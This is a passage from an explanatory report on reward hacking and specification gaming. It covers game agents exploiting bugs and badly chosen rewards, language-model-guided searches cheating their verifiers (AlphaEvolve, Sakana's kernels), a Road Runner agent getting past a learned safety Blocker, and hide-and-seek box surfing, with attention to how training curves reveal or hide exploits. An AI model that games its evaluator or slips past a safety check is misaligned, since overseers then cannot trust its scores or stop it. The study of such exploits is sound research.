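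The agent exploits the blinking-platform bug by completing the first level and then jumping between platforms, seemingly at random. The game fails to advance to the second level, and the agent keeps collecting points until the episode reaches its time limit. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over repeatedly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed the bug by watching the trained agents play and published a video of it, but could not explain why the game behaves this way. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

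Besides the final networks, the researchers saved an early version from each run after two hours or a billion frames of play, whichever came first. They then tested each saved network in 30 games. For comparison, they did the same with their own version of a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI. Within each column, the scores run from the best run to the worst, so a row does not necessarily follow one run:

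| Method and rank | Early network | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical, best | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Canonical, second | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Canonical, third | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
| OpenAI's method, best | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's method, second | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's method, third | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Only the best canonical run, and none of the three runs with OpenAI's method, ended with a score too high to reach without the bug. Its network found the bug in eight of 30 test games. If it scored between 0 and 20,000 points in each of the other 22, it must have averaged between about 930,000 and 990,000 in those eight, roughly forty times the previous record.

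The table also shows that every early network earned the same low score in all 30 of its test games, so none of them used the bug even once. The successful network must therefore have learned the exploit after its early version was saved, most likely in the last eight of the ten hours. A mutated copy may have used the bug sooner, but its influence would have been lost when the algorithm averaged the best 50 copies. Selection also used only the copies' ranks, not the size of the winner's lead.

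The published training curves give only limited evidence of how sudden the discovery was, because filtering out noise can flatten or spread out a brief spike. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that performance on these games tended to plateau for long periods. That is consistent with a sudden discovery, but they describe the same pattern for both algorithms across the set of games, including runs with no known exploit.

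The agents learned a second trick in Q\*bert, and the two published accounts of it differ. In both, the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, collects points for the kill, and repeats. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points to gain a new one. If so, the trick is an odd strategy within the game's rules. Lehman and colleagues describe it as a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life, which would make it an exploit.

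### Searches guided by language models

In the newest evolutionary systems, a language model replaces random mutation by rewriting the better programs in the population. A separate program, called the evaluator or verifier, runs and scores each new version. Evolved code could already cheat its tests without a language model, as when GenProg got around a limit on processor use by producing programs that slept forever. A language model can make larger and more purposeful changes, so it has more ways to exploit a weakness in the evaluator.

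In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that works in this way, to 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the verifier checked only separate points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. If a function must never be negative but the verifier checks only points on a grid, the function can dip below zero between them.

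Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, describes a numerical exploit in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve "promptly" placed many of the points in almost the same location. The triangle inequality shows why this passes. For a corner *v* and two points *p* and *q*,

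$$|d(v,p) - d(v,q)| \le d(p,q)$$

where *d* is the distance between two points. If four points lie closer together than the tolerance, their distances from *v* also differ by less than the tolerance, so the verifier counts them as equal wherever *v* is. Two such clusters would be enough to supply every corner of a polygon with four "equidistant" partners. A stricter tolerance alone would not help much, because the points could move even closer together. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or calculations that assume the worst about any rounding error.

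The researchers anticipated a similar exploit in the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's path as a series of positions, and the sofa could pass through a wall between two of them, as fast bodies can in a physics engine. The verifier therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa. Neither account includes a score trajectory for a run that used an exploit, although Georgiev and colleagues plot progress on an ordinary problem about inequalities.

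Alex Novikov, who worked on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, listed exploits from memory for Dharna and colleagues. Some evolved programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for ordinary ones. Another program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Novikov does not say when in the runs these programs appeared.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that combined evolutionary search with language models to produce kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor, such as matrix multiplication. Sakana described these kernels as 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of them and found that the system had cheated. Sakana then acknowledged a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement quoted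 in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how a generated kernel could pass the correctness check in KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks, without doing the calculation. The evaluation first runs a reference kernel, which computes the right answer, and then runs the generated one. The generated kernel can fetch the reference kernel's result instead of computing its own. Fetching a result usually takes much less time than computing it, so the generated kernel also appears very fast.

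*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Sakana, measured how much such weaknesses inflated speedups. The researchers ran an evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks. In each generation, language models proposed eight kernels, and the four that looked most likely to be correct were tested on a real processor. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when the researchers excluded the tasks with known flaws. Individual kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50x to 120x.

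The evaluation organisation METR had earlier found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. If the researchers excluded a similar number, the average speedup on the excluded tasks must have been nearly tenfold. Some flawed tasks have correct outputs so small that rounding errors can exceed them. If every correct value is smaller than the check's error tolerance, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros. Timing was also unreliable for small kernels, because work on the CPU could take up most of the measured time.

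Lange and colleagues plot speedup on these tasks against the number of tries and find that more tries lead to better speedups. But they report the contribution of the loopholes only as a difference between final averages, so it is unknown whether a typical search found its loophole immediately or after several generations of legitimate improvements.

Some exploits are present from the start and cause no sudden jump in score. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its cache, a small store of fast memory. The search ran for fifty iterations in a cache simulator, and higher-scoring rules served as examples for later ones. Each rule had to report how much memory it used for its own records. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty rules reported too little. The evaluator had recorded an improvement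 of 3 to 5.1 percent over discarding the oldest item first.

Every rule had the fault, so selection could not have favoured rules that had it. The language model probably made the same accounting mistake each time. By the usual definition, onset came at the first step, so a researcher watching the scores for a sudden rise would not have seen one.

### How many cases have a published curve

Of these episodes, only Q\*bert and Sakana's kernels have a published curve. The kernel curve shows speedup without separating cheating from real gains, and neither curve shows the exploit rate. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues print a fitness curve for the older cases, but the original papers on Sims's creatures, Feldt's aircraft, Cully's robot and the evolved radio may contain some.

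## What exploits have reinforcement-learning agents found?

The StarCraft II agents that ran out of the area their software controlled were training on a benchmark of small battles. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes the benchmark, which involves only controlling individual units, not gathering resources or building armies. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls all the opposing units.

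According to the account published by Dharna and colleagues, the misleading rise in rewards that Jakob Foerster recalls happened in the first experiments without intermediate rewards. After the agents left the area, the game's script controlled both armies.

For an untrained team, which presumably loses nearly every battle, that is a large improvement, and it takes little skill. The units only have to keep moving until they cross a boundary, whereas winning by fighting takes precise control of each unit and coordination among separate agents. Leaving should also have helped less as the agents got better at fighting, and very little once they could beat the script. A score that levelled off at the script's success rate might have revealed the exploit, but Foerster gives no scores and no curve.

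### Rewards that refill

In the same project, intermediate rewards led to another unwanted behaviour. To guide the agents, the designers rewarded them for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the benchmark, recalls that the agents stopped finishing off Protoss units when they had the chance, and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and depleted them again.

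An agent that immediately kills an enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points earns credit for 150 points of damage, but one that lets the shield refill four times first earns credit for 350. Each refill adds 50 points, so training could have strengthened the habit gradually, without a lucky discovery. Regenerating shields are a normal rule of the game, so the problem is a badly chosen reward, as with the reappearing targets in CoastRunners.

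It is unclear which of the two behaviours came first. Dharna and colleagues describe the escape as happening after the team patched the shield problem, while Foerster places the escape in the first experiments.

Peter Whidden had a similar problem in 2024 with an agent for *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which thousands of actions can pass without any reward. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent quickly left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden found the cause by studying the place where the agent was stuck, and fixed the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be.

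These stories all come from the people who ran the experiments, so the descriptions of behaviour are fairly trustworthy. Dharna and colleagues circulated a call for anecdotes through their networks and on social media, and approached researchers whose stories they had already heard. Their call was for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so the collection can't show how common exploits are. In it they also requested a quick summary of each case and did not mention training logs, which helps explain why so few accounts include a training curve.

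### An Oracle that was not there

In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack, one of the game's harder tasks. The Oracle is a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels, and earlier methods had often failed to reach it. The researchers gave their agent additional rewards from a model that imitated a language model's judgement of what looks like progress.

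The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, which nobody had achieved before. When the researchers analysed the episodes, they found that it stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen takes on a random new appearance at each time step. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward software checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

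Waiting is enough to make this work. Suppose that a neighbouring monster has a 1-in-400 chance of looking like the Oracle at each time step. The chance that it has done so at least once after *n* steps is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{399}{400}\right)^n$$

which passes 40 percent after about 200 steps.

The agent exploited the reward software around the game, which treated whatever the player saw as real. NetHack itself worked correctly. The exploit rate may have been higher than the 40 percent success rate, because the agent could eat the mold and still run out of time or die. Dharna and colleagues don't include a training curve, so we can't tell whether the agent had passed onset or how fast its success rate rose.

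Agents trained with other methods in the same environment had not found the trick. Klissarov's team suspected that the additional rewards had made their agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, an environment where one method has found no exploits may still contain some that a method with better exploration will find.

### Items that nobody crafted

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play the building game *Minecraft* with a simulated keyboard and mouse. Because random play would rarely earn a reward in such a large world, they first taught a neural network to imitate people in online videos. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so a second network inferred the actions from the frames. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agents for obtaining items on the way to goals such as a diamond.

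In Minecraft, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory fast enough can make the item appear without crafting it. The item is useless, and the game does not count it as crafted, but the reward software counted it as obtained. A reinforcement-learning agent learned to use this glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table. Without a real table, it could not make the wooden pickaxe it needed to mine materials for better items.

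The exploit therefore limited the agent's score as well as its true performance. A simple model shows why training could still favour it. Let *r* be the reward for the table, *c* the chance that an honest attempt to craft one succeeds, *R* the value of everything that a real table makes possible, and *q* the chance that the agent gets that far. Honest crafting is worth more than the glitch only if

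$$c\,(r + qR) > r$$

With r = 1, R = 10 and c = 0.5, crafting without the glitch is the better choice only if the agent reaches the later rewards more than one time in ten. An agent that almost never makes a pickaxe learns from experience that the glitch yields more reward.

This fits what happened when the researchers continued training from another version of the network, which had specialised in the first few minutes of human play, when people reliably make crafting tables and simple tools. The glitch did not take hold. They suggest that this early-game model was more likely to craft properly. In terms of the formula, *c* and *q* would have been high from the start, so even if the agent had come across the glitch, it would have lost more than it gained. Dharna and colleagues give no scores or curve with which to test the researchers' hypothesis.

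### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

A similar trap exists in the Atari game *Road Runner*, where the player controls a bird that eats seed and runs from a coyote. If the bird dies at the right moment, the player has to repeat part of the first level. Agents earn more points there than on the second level, which takes them a long time to master, so they learn to get the bird killed. A good player would score more by moving on. The game seems to work as designed, so this original version of the trick is a scoring problem.

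In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to train an agent that would never die on the first level. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced every dangerous action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, on 20,000 frames of these decisions, and it took over from the person, with the game running at full speed.

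Deaths were very rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision. The researchers saw in the videos that the Blocker was still preventing the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the level, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Unlike the old trick, the new one was an exploit in the strict sense, because it depended on a fault in the software around the game.

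Saunders and colleagues plot the reward and death rate during training and mark the point at which the agent learned the exploit. The death rate had spiked a few times before then, but reward tended to be low during those spikes, so the researchers concluded that they were ordinary failures of the Blocker. With the exploit, dying increased the agent's reward. The reward curve alone would not have shown whether the agent was playing better or dying to gain points.

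Random exploration was enough for the agent to get around the Blocker without any knowledge of it. Exploration produced many slightly different deaths, the Blocker failed to stop some of them, and the ones that led to more points became more frequent. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found other gaps in an even earlier version of the Blocker.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with about one in 200 without supervision.

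### A key that came back

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a much harder Atari game, in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one game of their own and trained an agent starting near the end of the recording. Once at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts matched or beat the recorded score from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the agent could play from the beginning.

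The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, compared with 71,500 in about 15 minutes in the recorded game. It mostly followed the recording but picked up more diamonds. After almost nine minutes of play, enough time had passed for a key to reappear, and the agent used it to continue by a different route, which its trainers had not known was possible.

Salimans and Chen call the reappearing key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", but the notes that OpenAI published with the code call it a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original Atari console. The agent's use of the key is a simulator exploit only if the key doesn't return on a real console. Otherwise, the agent found a feature of the original game that its trainers didn't know about. Neither source reports a test on the original hardware, which could settle the question.

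How much the exploit added to the score is also uncertain, because the additional 3,000 points include the diamonds. The final score and the video are available for the game, but a training curve is not. There was only one run, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and was too expensive to repeat.

The exploit might not have shown up even in a log of the measure that controlled the training. That measure counted how many attempts matched or beat the recording, so an attempt that beat it by thousands of points counted the same as a tie.

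### A humanoid that slid on its hips

Simulated walking tasks usually end an episode as soon as the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, since the penalties for thrashing on the ground would otherwise count against the good steps before the fall.

Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the height limit to see what would happen. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself forward with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the floor. Their algorithm sorts gaits by foot contact, like the one that found the six-legged robot's walk on its elbows, and in both cases a gait without any foot contact had seemed impossible.

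Here too, nothing suggests that the physics failed, so the gait is an unexpected solution. The height limit had prevented it by ending the episode at every fall, so moving on the hips could not earn any reward. A behaviour can therefore appear abruptly after researchers change a rule, even if the agent would have learned it gradually without the rule. The account that Batra's team gave to Dharna and colleagues includes neither the robot's speed nor a curve.

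### Cartwheels that broke MuJoCo

The best-documented physics exploit in this group involves HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged simulated animal that earns reward for running forward fast. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used an existing algorithm that learns to predict the animal's movements and uses those predictions to plan its actions. They tested how much better it would do if a computer, instead of a human expert, chose its settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead to plan.

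The final scores on HalfCheetah were about ten times as high as with the expert's settings. Some agents had stopped running and turned continuous cartwheels, which made them much faster. In some runs they became so fast that the numbers overflowed and the simulation broke down. A blog post about the same work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), reproduces the kind of warning MuJoCo gave, which was that an acceleration was huge or undefined and "The simulation is unstable."

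An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is roughly the forward speed in metres per second, so dividing a score by 1,000 gives the approximate average speed. Agents that ran scored around 10,000, or about 10 m/s. The five best agents in one experiment scored around 50,000, or about 50 m/s (180 km/h). At that speed, a body moves half a metre in a time step of 0.01 s. Errors in the contact forces may well have helped the animal to accelerate, but neither account examines this. The cartwheel could be a valid gait that became too fast for the simulator to model accurately, or it could have gained energy from the simulator's errors from the start.

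The overflow did not benefit the agent that caused it, because it stopped that agent's training. In Feldt's aircraft simulator, by contrast, an overflow silently turned a crushing force into a perfect score. The researchers learned from MuJoCo's warning that something was wrong, without having to watch a video.

The published learning curves need to be read with some care, because the tuning method that did best in the search can spread an exploit faster than any one agent learns it. This method, population-based training, trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' settings, so an agent that has learned to cartwheel can pass the skill on in a single replacement. In the experiment that had produced the highest scores, the best agents' scores fell by 75 percent when the agents' recorded experience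 was not copied.

Zhang and colleagues plot the average score of the five best agents at each point in the search. If all five start out running for 10,000 points each and then switch, one after another, to cartwheels worth 50,000, each switch raises the average by 8,000, so five abrupt jumps could look like one fairly steady climb. The plot also ends where a third of the agents in a population have crashed. That endpoint marks where the simulation broke, but the plot doesn't show how many agents were turning cartwheels or when the first one began.

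Another version of the tuning method accidentally prevented the exploit. It let agents return to an earlier state if their performance had dropped. When the researchers used it to tune the planner's settings, the whole population learned to run fast, but most agents finished at around 10,000 points and none learned to cartwheel. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent has to stumble and fall before it can turn a fall into a roll. Stumbling lowers the score, so this version kept replacing the stumbling agents with better runners before they could learn to roll, which earns the highest scores.

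Chance also played a part. When the researchers repeated the training with the best settings each method had found, the changing schedules of settings from population-based training did not carry over reliably, even to new runs of the same task. On HalfCheetah, settings that stayed fixed throughout a run did better in these repeats.

### Sorting the cases by their record

Road Runner is the only case with a published curve on which researchers marked the exploit, and there the clearest change is in the death rate. The HalfCheetah curves show very high scores but not when the cartwheels began. The StarCraft escape is the main example of a rise that hid an exploit, but the evidence for the rise is Foerster's memory.

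| Case | What led to recognition | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|
| **Change visible in a published curve** | | |
| Road Runner, top of the screen | Rising death rate, then videos | Curves of reward and deaths, with the exploit marked |
| HalfCheetah cartwheels | Not stated; MuJoCo also gave a warning | Average of the five best agents, final scores, video |
| **Rise that hid the exploit** | | |
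| StarCraft, leaving the area | Looking at the agents' behaviour | Recollection of rising rewards |
| **No curve** | | |
| StarCraft shields | Not stated | Recollection |
| *Pokémon Red* | Studying where the agent got stuck | Recollection |
| NetHack | Analysing episodes | Success rate of 40 percent |
| Minecraft | Not stated | Description |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Not stated | One final score and a video |
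| Humanoid | Not stated | Description |

Kieto's learned battle game from 2026 is another example of a hidden rise, and it is better documented than the StarCraft case because it has a log of real wins.

The original papers on StarCraft, NetHack, Minecraft and the humanoid may contain training curves that Dharna and colleagues did not reprint. A reward curve would show whether the score had jumped, but to find out when the exploit appeared, someone would also have to count how many saved episodes contained it.

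## What did the hide-and-seek curves show before box surfing?

Box surfing has the fullest published record of any exploit of simulated physics. Baker and colleagues plot the reward from three independent training runs, how far the agents moved objects, and how many objects they locked. They also date each change of strategy. They don't count the episodes in which a seeker surfed, so even this record doesn't include an exploit rate.

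### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo. Each arena contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls. The program generates a new arrangement for every episode. An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

For the first 96 of the 240 time steps the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The other 144 steps count. If *f* is the fraction of those steps at which a seeker can see at least one hider, each seeker's total for the game is

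$$144\,(2f - 1)$$

and each hider's total is the same number with the opposite sign, leaving aside a penalty for leaving the arena. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

Both teams learn by self-play, training against each other and improving together. According to *OpenAI*, a student report on the project (Ortega and Rodríguez, 2019), the program also has a 5 percent chance of bringing in an older version of the policy, to keep the agents from adapting too narrowly to their latest opponents.

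### Six strategies in order

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. The hiders then learned to build a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort and jump in, and the hiders responded by taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. Much later, the seekers began box surfing. The hiders' last response was to lock every box before building their fort.

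The first four dates below come from Baker and colleagues. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Appeared after about | Episodes since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Forts | 25 million episodes | 25 million |
| Ramp use | 100 million | 75 million |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | 380 million | 270 million |
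| Locking every box | 458 million | 78 million |

These episode counts are rough. In a separate experiment on the scale of training, Baker and colleagues' default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, about 20 percent more than in the table. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, and *Ready or Not*, a short news summary, puts it at around 450 million. The last figure is so close to the count for locking every box that it may refer to that stage instead.

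The date for surfing is also a single number for three runs, and it marks when the researchers judged that the seekers had learned the skill, not when surfing first occurred. Some seeker may have ridden a box a few centimetres tens of millions of episodes earlier without anyone noticing.

### Why a seeker can ride a box

A seeker first brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and pushes itself towards the fort, and the box moves with it.

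In reality this would not work. A person who stands on a crate and pushes forward has only the crate to push against, so the crate gets an equal push backwards and the two forces cancel. In hide-and-seek, the action "move" applies a force *F* to the agent from outside, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Once the agent has hold of the box, the two accelerate as one body:

$$(m + M)\,a = F - \mu\,(m + M)\,g$$

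*m* and *M* are the masses of the agent and the box, μ is the coefficient of friction between the box and the floor, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The box slides whenever *F* is larger than the friction term. If the force had to come from the agent's contact with the box, *F* would drop out of the equation and the box would not move.

Box surfing exploited a flaw in a rule the designers had written for moving the agents, not a numerical error. MuJoCo calculated the bodies' motion from the forces it was given. A smaller time step would have weakened the trick used by Sims's twitching swimmers, but it would not have prevented surfing.

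It is debatable whether surfing counts as an exploit, since the researchers were delighted with it. Baker told Thor Benson (2019) of the news site *Inverse* that it was probably the team's biggest surprise, and the published results present it as one of six stages of increasingly skilled tool use. But Baker and colleagues also list it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that their agents used, and OpenAI writes that the team did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. That fits the definition of an unintended mechanic. The team was looking for unplanned behaviour, so an exploit could be a success for them, as it could not be for someone training a robot to walk.

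### Reading the curves side by side

The reward curve in this game shows which team is winning, and each new strategy can shift it towards either team. Ortega and Rodríguez describe such swings in a simpler version of the game with one ramp. Reward moved towards the seekers when they learned to chase, strongly towards the hiders when they learned to block the doors of a room with boxes, and back towards the seekers when they learned to use the ramp.

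But a swing doesn't identify its cause, and a new skill may not produce one. Suppose that the seekers can see a hider for 20 percent of the scored steps, which gives them −86 points per game, and that surfing would raise this to 70 percent. If they surf in half of their games, their average rises by 72 points on a scale that runs from −144 to 144. Even this large rise could be partly hidden if the hiders were getting better at something else in the meantime. (The percentages are invented, because Baker and colleagues don't report how much surfing was worth.)

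OpenAI considered rating each version of the agents by its results against earlier versions, as chess players are rated. Such a rating would be a more reliable sign of improvement than reward, but it wouldn't show whether the agents had found something new or were getting better at something they already did.

The object-use curves are more specific. When the hiders learned to build forts, they began to move and lock boxes much more during the preparation phase. The two ramp strategies should be about as easy to recognise as fort building, since seekers have to move a ramp to use it and hiders have to lock it to stop them.

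For surfing, however, Baker and colleagues found only a slight increase in box movement, even though surfing moves a box across the arena. This is probably largely because they recorded only the largest movement of any box in a game. Hiders had by then been moving boxes for more than 300 million episodes, so the largest movement was presumably high already, and a surfed box would raise it only by travelling further than every other box in the game. The measure also didn't include who moved the box or in which direction. OpenAI mentions the missing direction as a weakness of such statistics.

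Counting the time steps a seeker spent on top of a moving box would have detected surfing directly. The simulator had the positions needed to calculate this, but nobody would have thought to log it without already suspecting that surfing was possible.

The hiders' response may have been easier to see than the exploit itself, because the researchers were already plotting the number of locked boxes.

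### A wait of 270 million episodes

More than half of the training fell between ramp defence and box surfing. The default model took 34 hours to play its first 132.3 million episodes, and at that pace the interval would have lasted nearly three days. According to Quanta Magazine, the team suspected that the run had finished, so they evidently saw no sign in the curves during that interval that another strategy was coming.

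Why it took so long has to be inferred, but the number of steps must be part of the answer. A seeker had to bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, cross onto the box, grab it, ride it in the right direction and arrive before the game ended. Most of these steps bring no reward by themselves, and the first takes the seeker away from the hiders it is supposed to be looking at. If random exploration completed each of five such steps one time in twenty, the whole sequence would occur in one game out of 3.2 million, or about 84 times in 270 million games, which would give the updates very little to reinforce.

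The real odds were probably better. Quanta Magazine notes that a seeker on top of a box can look over walls, so a clumsy ride that ended short of the fort might still have earned a few points. The seekers also already knew how to climb ramps. They had little use for that skill once the hiders locked the ramps away, but occasional games against older hiders, who left the ramps free, may have helped them retain it.

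After the seekers learned to surf, the hiders took roughly 70 to 80 million episodes to learn a defense, compared with only 10 million for the ramps. One plausible reason is that there are only two ramps to lock but up to nine boxes. A seeker needs just one unlocked box to surf, so the hiders have to lock all of them within about 96 steps. Ortega and Rodríguez report that teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more, which suggests that a single hider was short of time.

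### Did surfing depend on the locked ramps?

The hiders' defence may have made the exploit possible. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp. The hiders locked both ramps at the edge of the arena, which stopped the seekers from moving them, but the seekers could still use them as steps.

Box surfing required a reachable ramp and an unlocked box, but the ramp did not have to be locked, since a seeker could climb onto a box from a free ramp just as well. However, while a seeker could push a ramp straight to the fort, it had little reason to take a box to the ramp, climb up and ride back. Locking the ramps removed the easier route and made surfing worth learning. Baker and colleagues did not test this interpretation.

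The simpler version of the game offers weak support. There the hiders defended themselves by taking the ramp into their room, out of the seekers' reach. This ramp defence is the last strategy listed for that game, and surfing does not appear. But the record covers only 43.4 million episodes, and ramp defence started at 14.5 million. In the main game, surfing came after about three and a half times as many episodes as ramp defence. At the same ratio, surfing would have started at about 50 million episodes in the simpler game, after the record ends.

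An experiment could settle the matter with fairly little compute by the standards of this project. It would continue training from a version saved at the ramp defence stage, with the locked ramps left in place in one set of runs and deleted after the preparation phase in another. A third set, in which hiders could not lock ramps at all, would show whether seekers ever surf when they have an easier way in.

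### Batch size and random worlds

Whether a run reached box surfing depended on choices unrelated to the faulty rule, such as batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. Baker and colleagues measured batch size in short chunks of play, with a default of 64,000. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more needed similar numbers of episodes to reach ramp defence, though larger batches took much less time. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 did not reach ramp defence within their allotted episodes.

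The threshold is plausible because averages over small batches are noisier and can easily hide the effect of a rare success. The size of the neural network also mattered, but less. VentureBeat reports that increasing it from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters cut the number of episodes needed for learning by a factor of 2.2.

When Baker and colleagues randomised the arenas less, fewer of the six strategies emerged, and the hiders sometimes used a cruder strategy instead, such as running away while holding a box as a shield. A simple trick presumably works every time in a fixed arena, so there is less pressure to replace it. Training could take far more episodes when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or when the arena could contain fewer elongated boxes.

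All of these runs would have had the same rule that let agents push themselves along in mid-air. A laboratory that used a batch of 16,000, or stopped the default run at 300 million episodes, would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that its simulator was sound. The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack also supports the conclusion that a run without an exploit doesn't show a simulator is sound. The hide-and-seek evidence is stronger in one respect, because the default run went without a reported case of surfing for most of its length and then produced it.

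### Running away and getting rid of ramps

The agents found other exploits, which are much less well documented. Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of them, but the descriptions include no dates, rates or curves.

In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it indefinitely. The arena had no effective limit at that stage, and a hider could stay out of sight by keeping the box between itself and its pursuers, so it could collect the full reward for hiding without building anything. The researchers responded by adding a penalty of 10 points for agents that went too far outside the play area. A single deduction would hardly deter a hider that can earn 144 points by staying hidden, so the penalty presumably applies at every step spent outside, in which case 15 steps would cancel out a perfect score.

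Hiders also got rid of ramps by using a contact fault to push them out through the arena's outside walls, as Benson describes. This was a better defence than locking, because seekers can still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box but can't use one outside the arena. The trick would therefore have prevented box surfing as well as ordinary ramp use. Seekers found that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The descriptions of these two tricks don't mention a fix.

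The researchers left surfing in the game, and the hiders countered it by locking the boxes. This stopped surfing from helping the seekers but left the rule that allowed it unchanged. A seeker could still ride any box that the hiders failed to lock in time, so the hiders had to use part of every preparation phase to lock boxes. One extra condition in the code, allowing agents to push only while they touched the ground, would probably have removed the problem.

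## Why does measured performance jump?

A jump in the score has two stages. First, the run continues until the exploit happens by accident in one episode. The exploit then spreads from that episode to half of all episodes. Chance largely determines how long the first stage lasts. The length and shape of the spread depend mostly on the rule for turning scores into updates.

### The wait for the first occurrence

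Suppose that the exploit happens in any given episode with probability *q*, and that the run plays *N* episodes before each update. The chance that a batch contains the exploit at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

With q = 1/10,000 and N = 1,000, *P* is about 9.5 percent, so the first occurrence comes after 1/P ≈ 10.5 updates on average.

Individual runs differ widely around that average. About half encounter the exploit within seven updates, but one in 20 still hasn't after 30. The wait can easily differ by a factor of four between two runs with identical settings. The expected remaining wait also doesn't shrink as a run continues. A run that has gone 50 updates without the exploit still has 10.5 to go on average, and its score can't be used to predict when the exploit will appear, because nothing has yet happened that could affect the score.

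This calculation assumes that *q* stays constant, but ordinary learning usually changes it. In hide-and-seek, the seekers had to learn to climb ramps before they had much chance of surfing on a box. Learning can also make an exploit less likely. If each update multiplies *q* by 0.95, the expected number of occurrences over the rest of the run is only 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the chance that the exploit never happens is about e⁻², or 14 percent. So if random agents don't stumble on an exploit early, they can lose the chance as they become competent.

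### Three laws of growth

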